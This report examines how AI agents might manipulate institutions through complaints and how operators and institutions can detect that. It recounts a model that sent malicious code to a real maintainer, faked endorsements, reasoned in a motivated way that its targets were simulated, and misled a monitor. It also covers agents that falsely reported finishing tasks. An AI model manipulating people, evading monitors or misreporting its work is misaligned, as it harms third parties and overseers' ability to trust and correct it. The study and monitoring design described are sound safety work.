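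The malicious code means this was not legitimate input. But the emails and endorsements, like a slanted complaint, were aimed at getting a decision from someone with the power to make it. The fake endorsement would have served no purpose if the maintainers had already approved the code, so Mythos 5 almost certainly intended the approval in Ward and colleagues' sense. Mythos 5 also hid who was writing, which makes this manipulation by Carroll and colleagues' definition.

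It was less clear whether the model understood that it was dealing with real people. In its reasoning it called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute did not yet know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

### What the replays found

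To find out, the institute and Anthropic each took the record of that run, changed what the model had read or thought, and let the model continue without internet access. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's version. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet. Another AI model supplied the websites' responses. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16.

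Separately, the researchers stopped at the same point and asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer. With about four added statements, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But even with all 16 statements, it kept attacking in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

Anthropic's replays started at several points in the run, and Bot Mutiny gives the results. The table sets them beside the institute's.

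| Who ran the replay | Where it began | What changed | How often Mythos 5 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before the attack | Nothing | 83% |
| Anthropic | Before the attack | The model's own reasoning now noted possible harm to real people | 13% |
| The institute | Just before submitting the code | 16 statements that the maintainer was real and uninvolved | 100% |
| The institute | Just before submitting the code | The same 16, plus an instruction not to attack | 12% |
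| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | Nothing | 98% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | The record now showed that the developers were real | 95% |

Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum". The figures fit that idea, since the same sort of information had a large effect before the attack and almost none during it. But part of the difference may come from how the edits were written. Anthropic's early edit put a worry about harm into the model's own reasoning, while the institute added facts and left the model to draw the conclusion.

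Other models also showed the gap between conduct and stated judgement seen in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models often carried on attacking in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in three models.

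The researchers also listed 15 kinds of bad argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they observed in Mythos 5's explanations favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. In one, the model argued that a proper exercise would never target a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This argument assumes that the exercise included attacking the maintainer. Less capable Claude models made fewer such errors, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to finish the task, though they say their evidence about the cause is indirect.

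### The limits of replay

A replay comes closest to testing intention directly because it reruns the same decision with one belief changed. However, these replays mostly changed whom the attack would hurt rather than how useful it would be, so they provide more evidence about the model's caution than about its aim. To test the aim, a researcher could tell the model that the test network no longer used that project's software and see whether it still pressed the maintainer.

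An operator could do the same with the warehouse report by rewinding the agent to the moment before filing, telling it that inspectors had already booked a visit, and counting how often it still filed. If it filed in 24 of 25 unchanged replays but only three of 25 changed ones, that would be good evidence that it originally filed to get the visit, unless it held back only to avoid wasting the city's time with a duplicate report. Telling the agent instead that inspectors have no power over that building would help distinguish the two explanations.

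These methods all fail if the model recognises the test. In a further set of 100 invented hacking challenges, Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so its behaviour on the real internet might differ. The newer Claude models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards.

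The institute therefore can't tell whether the newer models have better values or are better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed. The same doubt would apply to an agent that stops filing complaints in replays.

Stated reasons are weaker evidence still, because they come from the system under investigation. In the institute's replays, models mentioned harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. A model that doesn't mention harm may not have considered it, or may have considered it without writing it down. A direct question also draws the model's attention to something it might otherwise ignore, so a sensible answer doesn't show that it made the same judgement during the task. Changes in the model's behaviour when its information changes are better evidence than its stated reasons.

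### Purpose in law

Courts have long had to decide when a bad purpose makes a permitted act unlawful. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* describes the tort of abuse of process as using a legal process against another person primarily for a purpose it was not designed for. In *Grainger v Hill* (1838), lenders had a ship's captain arrested over a debt that was not yet due, to make him hand over the ship's register, without which he could not sail. The court held them liable without requiring the captain to show that their claim on the debt was groundless.

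The main criticism of a test based on purpose alone is that it would catch too many litigants, since almost every litigant wants to put pressure on an opponent. Many American courts therefore also require an improper act after the filing, such as using the case to demand something the court could not award. Abuse of process is also a narrow tort, since a message to an inspectorate does not normally count as legal process.

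American competition law, by contrast, considers the merits of a petition before the petitioner's motive. It protects people who petition the government, even when they hope to damage a rival, unless the petition is a sham. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), film studios had sued a hotel that rented videodiscs to its guests, and the hotel replied that the copyright suit was a sham meant to restrain competition. The Supreme Court held that a court must find that no reasonable litigant could expect to win before it may ask whether the litigant wanted to hurt a competitor through the process itself rather than through its result. The studios had a reasonable case, so their motive did not matter.

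Critics object that this protects anyone with a plausible claim, however cynical their motives. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that a suit with some chance of success could still be a sham if the plaintiff would not have brought it without the collateral damage it caused. An agent might likewise send a string of plausible complaints to exhaust a small competitor with the work of answering them, whatever the inspectors decided.

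Market manipulation is the closest parallel to true but selective reporting, because the trades can be genuine. In *SEC v. Masri* (2007), the US securities regulator accused an investor of buying shares just before the market closed to keep their price up and avoid a loss on options he had sold. The court said such trades could be manipulation if the investor would not have made them without intending to move the price artificially. This test is nearly the same as Ward and colleagues' definition. Fischel and Ross (1991), in *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?*, argue that such a test is unworkable, because nothing observable distinguishes a manipulative trade from a legitimate one, and fear of prosecution will deter useful trading.

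The formal tests are hard to apply to complaints because a complainant is supposed to want the institution to act, whereas a trader is not supposed to trade in order to move the price. Someone who reports a blocked exit only because the report could get it cleared has an ordinary motive. Under the sham doctrine, indifference to the official result is grounds for suspicion. An operator that treated every sought inspection as misconduct would punish its agent for using the channel as the city intended.

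### The effect on honest complaints

Judging complaints by their purpose could also deter people whose complaints are true. Neighbours hold grudges, employees report managers who passed them over, and companies often know the most about their rivals' violations. If complainants had to prove a pure motive, the institution would lose much of its best information. The requirement would be hardest on people who can't write a complaint without an agent's help.

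For this reason, whistleblowing law has come to rely less on motive. In 2013 the UK stopped making good faith a condition of protection, though a tribunal can still reduce compensation by up to a quarter if a worker acted in bad faith. Under the European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowers, protection depends on whether reporters had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true, regardless of their motives.

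An institution can take the same approach and judge conduct, penalising false statements, invented witnesses and fake accounts without having to establish intent. Mythos 5's endorsement of its own code would break a rule about conduct even if the model sincerely believed the maintainer was simulated. But such a rule would not cover accurate reports that an agent selected to hurt one company.

Looking for a pattern across complaints can catch more than judging each one alone. In *USS-POSCO Industries v. Contra Costa County Building & Construction Trades Council* (1994), a federal appeals court asked whether unions had filed a series of suits without regard to their merits. It concluded that they had not, because 15 of the 29 suits had succeeded. That test would catch an agent that floods a city with weak complaints, but it would miss one that files only true complaints and chooses them selectively.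 To catch the second agent, a monitor would need to compare the hazards it found with the ones it reported.

The agent could disclose that an AI system wrote the report, whether it acts for a competitor, and whether it chose this site from a longer list, all without giving a reason for complaining. Tip lines that promise anonymity would need a narrower rule, perhaps requiring only a statement that an agent was involved, because naming the operator could identify the person behind the report.

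These replies work best together, with the institution judging the report and the operator investigating the agent's purpose. The operator should handle purpose because it can run replays without making any complainant defend a motive. If the replays suggest that the agent was acting on a user's request rather than its own plan, the operator has no reason to retrain it, and the user keeps the ordinary right to complain.

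### Training without rewarding the route

An operator can also try to remove the motive in training. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose rewarding an agent only for effects that do not pass through some "delicate" part of the world, such as a person's beliefs. For the warehouse agent, the delicate part would be the inspectorate's decision, *Z*. Ordinary training favours the action *a* with the highest expected reward, E[*R*(*a*, *Z*(*a*))]. The path-specific version uses

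E[*R*(*a*, *Z*(*a*<sub>0</sub>))]

where *a*<sub>0</sub> is a default action, here sending no report. The calculation holds the inspectors' decision at what it would have been without the agent's report.

Suppose improving the user's website would bring three new customers, while reporting the rival would bring five, all because inspectors would close the rival's warehouse for a day. Ordinary training favours the report. The path-specific objective gives no reward for the report, so the agent improves the website. If a user asks for a safety report, the operator can still reward the agent for filing it accurately, without adding any reward for the inspection that follows.

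The method removes a reason for the agent to influence the inspectors, but the agent can still influence them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the delicate part must withstand actions that aren't aimed at it. The operator also needs a causal model good enough to estimate what the inspectors would have done without the report, and has to name the protected routes in advance. If the operator protects only the route through the inspectorate, the agent can still gain its five customers by sending the same story to a newspaper.

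## What can the agent's operator and the receiving institution each detect alone?

Someone has to notice a report before the operator can investigate why its agent sent it. The operator and the receiving institution each have part of the evidence needed to notice it.

The operator can record its instructions, the model's written reasoning, the submitted text, any reply, and each tool call (a request to use a program such as a browser or an email client). These records usually end at a confirmation page. The operator seldom learns whether a clerk read the report, what priority it got or whose report it displaced. The institution has the report, its place in the queue and whatever the inspectors found. It doesn't know what task the agent was doing or which other hazards the agent left out.

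### Approval before submission

The operator's last chance to stop a report is just before the agent sends it. Software can hold the message, show the user the recipient and the text, and send it only if the user approves. A user who had seen nobody near a murder scene would probably have rejected an invented witness statement. Approval also leaves a record of who approved what wording.

The check is more reliable if it doesn't depend on the agent recognising which click submits a form. The browser could hold every request that sends data to a website for the user's approval, but pages also send data for searches and menus, so users would face constant prompts and soon approve them without reading. An operator could instead require approval only for recipients with dangerous powers, such as police forces and regulators.

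A user can't spot selective reporting unless the approval screen shows what the agent left out. A user might approve a true report about one warehouse but hesitate on learning that the agent had found 14 other blocked exits and was reporting none of them. A user who wanted only the rival inspected would approve the report anyway, so showing omissions mainly guards against plans the agent made itself.

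### Live classification of outgoing actions

A classifier can check far more actions than a person can. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In August it added a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a human.

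Anthropic then tested its monitors on the records of three break-ins by its models. The new blocking monitors reliably caught this behaviour. Anthropic also tested auto mode, a safeguard in its coding product that checks each proposed action and lets the agent try something else after a refusal. Auto mode would have denied 66% of the actions in one incident, 55% in another and only 7% in the third. Anthropic suggests that the third run looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier was instructed not to block.

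The same difficulty is worse for permitted reports, because a true report of a blocked exit looks ordinary whoever chose to send it. The classifier would have to compare the report with the task. If a user had asked only for more customers and the agent was writing to a fire inspector, the mismatch would be a good reason to pause and ask.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has also built tooling that blocked all the cases in its October disclosure, including the wrongly submitted forms. Blocking known cases is limited evidence that the tooling will catch unfamiliar ones, and the company did not rely on it. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that live internet access will stay off in the company's internal evaluations until it confirms that the tooling catches such behaviour reliably. That is a sound precaution for tests, but the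 makers of consumer agents can't copy it, because an agent that books classes and answers email has to be online.

### Searching transcripts afterwards

A later search can find what the live checks missed, if the operator kept the records and knows what to look for. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. The review began on July 23, 2026, and by the next day the company had found three incidents, involving six runs. It had used an AI agent to search quickly, and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident, from January.

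The company then ran the search of 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as severe. Anthropic says the transcripts included those from its red team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of subagents (agents that work for other agents), so they were mostly records of testing and training rather than of customers' use. The first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, on to Claude.

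The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale, and that Anthropic still took until August to find an incident from January. A search for influence through intake channels would be harder to narrow down, because signs of internet access, which are suspicious in a sealed test, appear in nearly every transcript of a consumer agent. The operator would have to filter for messages to public bodies and complaints desks, then judge which ones the agent should not have sent.

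As Rijo notes, Anthropic's October disclosure of wrongly submitted forms gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often its agents submit forms they shouldn't.

Many operators save money by checking only a sample. A blog post at ai.rud.is (August 2026) listed the rates at which Anthropic's offline monitors sampled its internal traffic. One checked 25% of the more consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic involving tools, and about 0.02% of everything else. Another checked 5% of certain responses involving tools. A second stage filtered out false alarms and passed about 50 cases a week to human researchers.

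Suppose an agent sends the 25 true reports from the city example in 25 separate sessions, and a monitor samples sessions at one of these rates. The monitor can detect that the reports all concern one company only if its sample includes at least two of them.

| Share of sessions sampled | Average number of the 25 reports checked | Chance of checking at least one | Chance of checking at least two |
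|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.25 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 5% | 1.25 | 72% | 36% |
| 0.2% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.02% | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.001% |

Even at a 25% sampling rate, a monitor that judges each session separately would see about six reports, each harmless on its own. To find the pattern, the operator has to group sessions by user and by the company they mention. Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents, which solves the sampling problem there, but the sessions would still need to be grouped.

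A search also depends on logging that keeps working when other safeguards are off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that stopped the system from blocking dangerous requests and from logging flagged ones. Until April 2026, finding the flagged exchanges would have required going back to the raw transcripts. An operator may have good reasons to turn off blocking for a test, but they seldom justify disabling logging as well.

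### Why an agent's own account is not enough

An operator can't safely rely on the agent's own account of what it did, though asking for one would save even more effort. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents fail. The agents had email accounts, file storage, a chat server and the ability to run commands. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer contradicted the report.

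In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner told the agent a made-up secret and then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email. It proposed what it called a "nuclear" solution, got the researcher's approval twice, and announced that it had reset the email account. It had actually disabled its own local email program and had not properly checked that the secret was gone. Someone who read only the announcement would have thought the email no longer existed.

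Shapira and colleagues could discover such failures because they had the chat logs and the machines as well as the agents' statements. The agents also kept daily notes of their activity, but they could edit those notes and their own operating instructions, so the notes were not an independent check. The study was designed to show that such failures happen, not to measure how often. It also gave untrusted people direct access to agents, which the software's security advice warns against.

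An agent's inaccurate account can mislead an automated monitor too. Anthropic ran an offline monitor on the incident in which Mythos 5 published malicious software, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and kept only the instructions, tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

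The opposite happened with another model. The monitor would probably have missed that model's break-in if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. An operator therefore does best to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning. To confirm that an agent filed a complaint, the operator should check the browser's record of what left the machine, or a receipt from the institution.

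### A few senders and many complaints

Institutions can miss even break-ins. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It had reached two of them by then, and neither had detected the activity. A report on a valid form gives staff even less reason for suspicion, so they have to look for patterns across many submissions.

The simplest pattern is concentration, where a few senders account for most of the items. Airports have dealt with it for years. *Airport Noise NIMBYism* (Dourado and Russell, 2016) found that Reagan National Airport in Washington received 8,760 noise complaints in 2015, and that 6,852 of them (78%) came from one house, almost 19 a day. If an airport had used those complaint counts to plan its flight paths, it would have planned them largely around one household.

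But the household may not have abused the system. The airport handled roughly 800 take-offs and landings a day, so each of those 19 complaints could have been about a different loud aircraft. A person who lives under a flight path, or works beside a dangerous machine, has more to report than other people. The other residents' silence is also ambiguous, because some may not have minded the noise and others may have thought complaining was useless.

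Software can concentrate complaints further. Since 2017 a service called Airnoise has let subscribers press a button when a plane disturbs them. The service identifies the aircraft from flight data and files the complaint. If thousands of people used such a service, the airport might receive all their complaints from one technical source, even though each came from a real person. The same would happen if a consumer agent sent all its users' reports from one company's servers.

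An institution can keep one frequent sender from setting its priorities without deciding whether anyone is abusing the system. It can count households as well as complaints, or merge reports of the same event, and still keep every complaint on file.

### Shared timing, wording and category

Coordinated senders may produce items that arrive together or read alike. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked* (Kao, 2017) grouped the comments by meaning rather than exact wording and found about 1.3 million that seemed to come from a single template. In 2021 New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student.

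Shared wording has innocent causes too. Charities and unions hand out model letters, and the people who sign them usually mean what they say. People who have never met may also get similar phrases from the same AI assistant. An institution should therefore compare a suspicious group of items with other AI-assisted items, not only with those written without AI.

Shared timing is just as ambiguous. A storm can lead hundreds of people to report fallen trees within an hour. OpenClaw, the agent software that Shapira and colleagues used, wakes each agent every 30 minutes by default and can also run tasks at a set time, such as 7 a.m. Reports could therefore arrive in regular bursts because their senders kept the default settings. Repeated messages may also result from a fault. One of the study's agents kept answering emails it had already answered until its owner gave it a rule for stopping.

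The receiving institution learns more from a sender's choice of category when staff later correct it. Suppose 5% of ordinary reports to a city use the category "immediate danger" and inspectors agree with most of them. If one sender uses it for 60% of reports and inspectors downgrade nearly all of those, the sender is getting faster treatment than the facts justify. The cause could be a confusing menu or an over-cautious agent, as with the scanner that sent curl 36 ordinary bugs labelled as possible vulnerabilities. The city can correct the priority without knowing the cause.

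### Checking accuracy later

An institution that investigates reports can track what share it confirms from each sender. A low share means little when the sender has filed only a few reports. If inspectors confirm half of all reports, a typical sender with five reports will have one or none confirmed about 19% of the time by chance. With 40 reports, the chance of eight or fewer confirmations is about 1 in 11,000, so a sender with that record is almost certainly less accurate than average.

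The institution can score senders on their past accuracy only if it can recognize repeat senders, which it often can't do with anonymous tips. A sender whose reports are true but selective would also get a perfect score.

Random inspections can help detect selective reporting. Suppose a city inspects 100 warehouses at random and finds 20 blocked exits, two of them at the company that the agent reported. This suggests that the company has about a tenth of the blocked exits, yet all 25 of the agent's reports concern it. The city can conclude that the reports are a poor guide to where the other blocked exits are, but not that the agent meant to harm anyone, since it may have had access only to that company's records.

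### Mass reporting on social media

Online platforms have the most practice with coordinated reports, because people often try to silence an account by getting many others to flag it. Meta treats this as a breach of its rules on inauthentic behaviour. In December 2021 it said it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members filed hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of complaints against activists and other critics of the government. EU law also requires platforms to suspend people who often submit plainly unfounded notices.

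Platforms also try to make the number of reports matter less. Instagram tells users that this number does not determine whether it removes a post. If reviewers apply the rule correctly, a thousand flags on a permitted post are no more likely to get it removed than one. The flags can still use up reviewers' time, and a reviewer or classifier can wrongly remove the post in response to any one of them.

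A platform can see how quickly the flags arrived, whether the accounts had flagged the same targets before, and how often reviewers upheld their complaints. A violent video may attract thousands of flags in minutes from unconnected people, so speed alone doesn't distinguish a campaign from public alarm. A group of accounts that repeatedly flags the same people, with few complaints upheld, is much better evidence of a campaign.

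### Community Notes

The social network X uses a different defence for Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write short corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) set out the method in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name. Leaving out later refinements, it predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

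*r*<sub>un</sub> = *μ* + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub>*f*<sub>n</sub>

where *μ* is the average rating, *i*<sub>u</sub> is how generous the rater is, and *f*<sub>u</sub> and *f*<sub>n</sub> place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the software learns from past ratings. What remains is *i*<sub>n</sub>, the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. The basic rule publishes a note if *i*<sub>n</sub> is at least 0.40.

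Suppose the average rating is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. If both sides give a note the top rating of 1, the ratings don't depend on viewpoint, so *i*<sub>n</sub> is 0.6 and the note appears. If one side gives it 1 and the other gives it 0, the ratings fit *f*<sub>n</sub> = 0.5 and *i*<sub>n</sub> = 0.1, and the note stays hidden. A thousand more top ratings from the first side would fit the same values, so the note would still be hidden.

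The drawback is that most notes never appear. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, examined 1.76 million notes from January 2021 to March 2025 and found that X had published fewer than 10%. The most prolific English-language contributor in that period seemed to be an automated account that warned of cryptocurrency scams. It wrote more than 43,000 notes, and about 3% appeared.

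In July 2025 X began a trial that lets AI systems openly write notes, which people still rate. Because an AI writer doesn't judge the notes, it can't get them published just by writing more of them. Its notes can still take up the raters' time, as the bug reports took up the time of curl's maintainers.

Few other institutions could copy the system directly. A police force can't show an anonymous tip to thousands of volunteers, and people's political disagreements are little help in judging whether a fire exit is blocked. An inspectorate could borrow the idea by giving extra weight to a hazard reported by unconnected people, such as a tenant, a delivery driver and a neighbour, provided it doesn't ignore hazards that only one person can see.

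### Detectors of AI-written text

An institution might try to find agents' reports by looking for machine-written prose, but early detectors made many mistakes. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023, having reported that it recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English-language exam. On average the detectors called 61% of these essays AI-written, but they made few such errors on essays by American schoolchildren.

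The best detectors of AI-written text have improved much. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the strongest commercial detector made almost no errors on medium and long passages, while an open-source detector wrongly flagged a large share of human-written passages. Short texts are harder to classify because they contain less evidence, and many tips and complaints are only two or three sentences long.

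Even a perfect detector would not give many institutions the information they need. If the rules allow AI help, a positive result shows only that the sender used a permitted tool. It doesn't show whether an agent acted alone or a tenant asked a chatbot to tidy up a letter, or whether the exit is blocked. AI had played some part in every recent report to curl, so a detector would have flagged them all, including the ones that exposed real flaws.

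Detecting AI-written text is more useful where the sender's own words are the evidence, as in a witness statement, or where officials treat each letter as one person's considered opinion. Even then, officials should respond to a flag by asking the sender how they used AI, because a witness may have used it only to translate.

### The base-rate problem

Campaigns usually make up a small part of what an institution receives, so most of the items that even a good detector flags are false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items belong to a campaign, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 campaign items and 495 others, so only about 15% of the 585 flagged items belong to the campaign.

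In general, if a share *p* of items belongs to campaigns, and the detector catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *w* of the others, the share of flags that are right is

*sp* / [*sp* + *w*(1 − *p*)]

When *p* is small, the result depends much more on *w* than on *s*. Catching all 100 campaign items instead of 90 would raise the share of correct flags to only 17%. The table shows changes that help more.

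| Situation | Items flagged | Correctly flagged | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.5% instead of 5% | 140 | 90 | 65% |
| Campaign sends 1,000 of the 10,000 items | 1,350 | 900 | 67% |
| Flagged items must also fail a second, independent check with the same error rates | 106 | 81 | 77% |

The last row assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. That may be nearly true of a wording detector and an accuracy score, but two detectors that both react to formal prose would wrongly flag many of the same people.

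A detector whose flags are right 15% of the time is still useful for deciding what to read, though it would be a poor basis for deleting anything. If each item takes ten minutes to review, checking all 10,000 would take about 1,670 hours, while checking the 585 flagged items would take 98 hours and find 90 of the 100 campaign items.

### The cost of filtering too much

If the institution discards all the flagged items, it loses 5.5 genuine ones for every campaign item it removes. That makes sense only if acting on a campaign item does more than 5.5 times as much harm, on average, as ignoring a genuine one. This might be true of duplicate comments on a parking scheme. It is almost certainly not true of tips about a missing child, because following a false tip wastes some officers' time, while missing a genuine one could lead to the child's death.

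The losses may also fall unevenly. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,900 genuine items come from people writing in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of their items and 3.3% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still 5%, but these people receive 40% of the wrongful flags while sending a tenth of the genuine items. A filter that penalised AI-assisted writing could have a similar effect, because AI is most helpful to people who find official letters hardest to write.

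Other barriers have the same drawback. A fee or an identity check reduces careless and dishonest reports, but it also deters poor complainants and frightened witnesses. Judging reports by the sender's past accuracy is fairer, provided the institution doesn't treat a lack of history as a bad sign, since the only witness to a crime may never have contacted the police before.

Milder responses keep most of the benefit. Staff can merge duplicates, ask the sender a follow-up question, or send a flagged item to a human reviewer without changing its place in the queue. If the institution does discard items, staff can read a random sample of them to measure how many were genuine. In the example, a sample of 200 discarded items would contain about 169 genuine ones.

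## What records would let the two sides trace an input together?

The Philadelphia police could trace the false murder tip only after Anthropic came forward. Joint records would let either side start the search. The records would also have to keep an item traceable after an institution merges it with others, rewords it or passes it to another office.

The records have to show which agent sent the item, for whom, under what task, when, how the institution sorted it, who decided what to do, and what followed. Ordinary logs contain little of this because they tie actions to an account. Tang and Saadé point out that an agent may log in once and then carry out thousands of actions, possibly for several people. They recommend also recording what the agent had permission to do and how that permission passed from one system to the next.

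### A sample record for one report

Take the agent that reported a rival warehouse's blocked exit to win its user more customers. This time the city ranks the week's 125 reports by urgency and inspects the top 40.

| Question | Sample entry | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent? | Agent 7F3, run by an operator called Fernway | Both |
| For whom? | User 20518, who owns a competing warehouse | Operator |
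| Under what task? | "Find me more customers"; the user approved the report at 10:41 | Operator |
| What did the agent leave out? | 14 blocked exits at other companies | Operator |
| What did it send, and when? | "Fire exit blocked by pallets", May 4, 10:42, trace identifier 9c41e7 | Both |
| How did the city sort it? | Fire safety, ranked 33rd of 125 | City |
| Who decided? | Clerk 12 approved a visit on May 5 at 9:15 | City |
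| Whose report lost its visit? | The one ranked 41st, about a bakery | City |
| What followed? | On May 7 an inspector found the exit blocked and ordered the company to clear it | City |

A trace identifier is a code that travels with an item so that people can match records kept in different places. Because both sides hold it, neither has to hand over its whole file. If the city grew suspicious of the report, it could send Fernway the code and ask about the task. Fernway could use the same code to ask the city whether anyone had visited the warehouse.

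The rows about the 14 other exits and the bakery go beyond the seven questions and are the least likely to exist. The operator would have to keep what the agent found as well as what it sent, and the city would have to save the week's ranking, including the reports it never acted on. Without those two rows, the record would show only an accurate report and a justified inspection. Even with them, it would show only the order of events. Estimating what would have happened without the agent requires the kinds of comparison described earlier.

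### Agent identifiers and activity logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching an identifier to an agent's more significant outputs. The identifier could show only that an AI agent was involved, or it could identify the particular agent. If it identifies the agent, a regulator could look up the agent's card, a file that might list the underlying model, the tools the agent can use, its goals, and the people and companies responsible for it.

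They also propose activity logs, kept both by the company running the agent and by the services the agent uses. The company's logs better show how the agent behaved, and the services' logs better show its effects. This matches the division in the sample record. Chan and colleagues want operators to log more detail where the risk is higher, so an agent that writes to the police would need a fuller record than one that books restaurants.

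They warn that operators may have to keep logs long after an agent has stopped running, because its effects can appear later. Operators may also have to combine the logs of different agents when one continues another's work. Otherwise, a user who started a new agent for each of 25 reports would appear in the records as 25 unrelated senders.

Large operators keep logs for their own use, but as of late 2026 they have no common scheme for identifying agents to outsiders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) describes a workshop whose participants warned of a "traceability crisis". They wanted minimum standards that work across platforms, and did not expect the industry to agree on good practice quickly.

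### Authenticated delegation

An identifier shows which agent sent a report but not whether anybody gave it permission. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, suggest adding that information to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". Their scheme uses three tokens, which are small digitally signed files:

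1. The user logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token describing the user.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider, and a second token describes the agent.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two, sets out what the agent may do and gives an expiry date.

The city would check the signature and confirm with the provider that the first two tokens are valid. The delegation token can also carry a summary of the agent's goal and a web address for audit records, which the city could use to reach the operator's log directly.

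Agents sometimes pass work to other agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, would require the receiving system to check every handoff in the chain. It would also bar agents from passing on more permission than they had.

Delegation is better at limiting which resources an agent can use than what it does with them. South and colleagues note that formal permissions suit definite resources, such as a folder or a website, but work poorly for open-ended tasks. A token allowing the agent to file safety reports with the city would cover all 25 reports about one rival. If the goal summary read "find more customers", it might give the city a clue, but a user who wanted to hide the motive could write "improve local safety".

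OAuth and OpenID Connect are in everyday use, but the versions for agents are still proposals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up the subject in February 2026, when Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, outlined a possible project. NIST (2026) asked the public about auditing and non-repudiation, which means being able to prove later who did something. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a demonstration project. In November the project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the responses and was still inviting comments. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the page now uses for AI.)

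Inputs from consumer agents are harder to trace. NIST's *Back to the Future*, written by two staff members, states that people commonly share their own passwords with agents. The receiving institution then sees the user logging in and may have no sign that an agent is involved. A company can forbid its employees to do this, but a city has no such control over its residents. Work on credentials that tie a consumer's agent to its user is at an early stage.

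### Signed web requests

A simpler tool identifies the service that sent a web request. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard published in 2024, lets a sender sign chosen parts of a request. A working group called Web Bot Auth is adapting it for automated traffic. Under the group's current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent signs its request with the private key and includes the public key's address. The city's server then fetches the public key and checks the signature.

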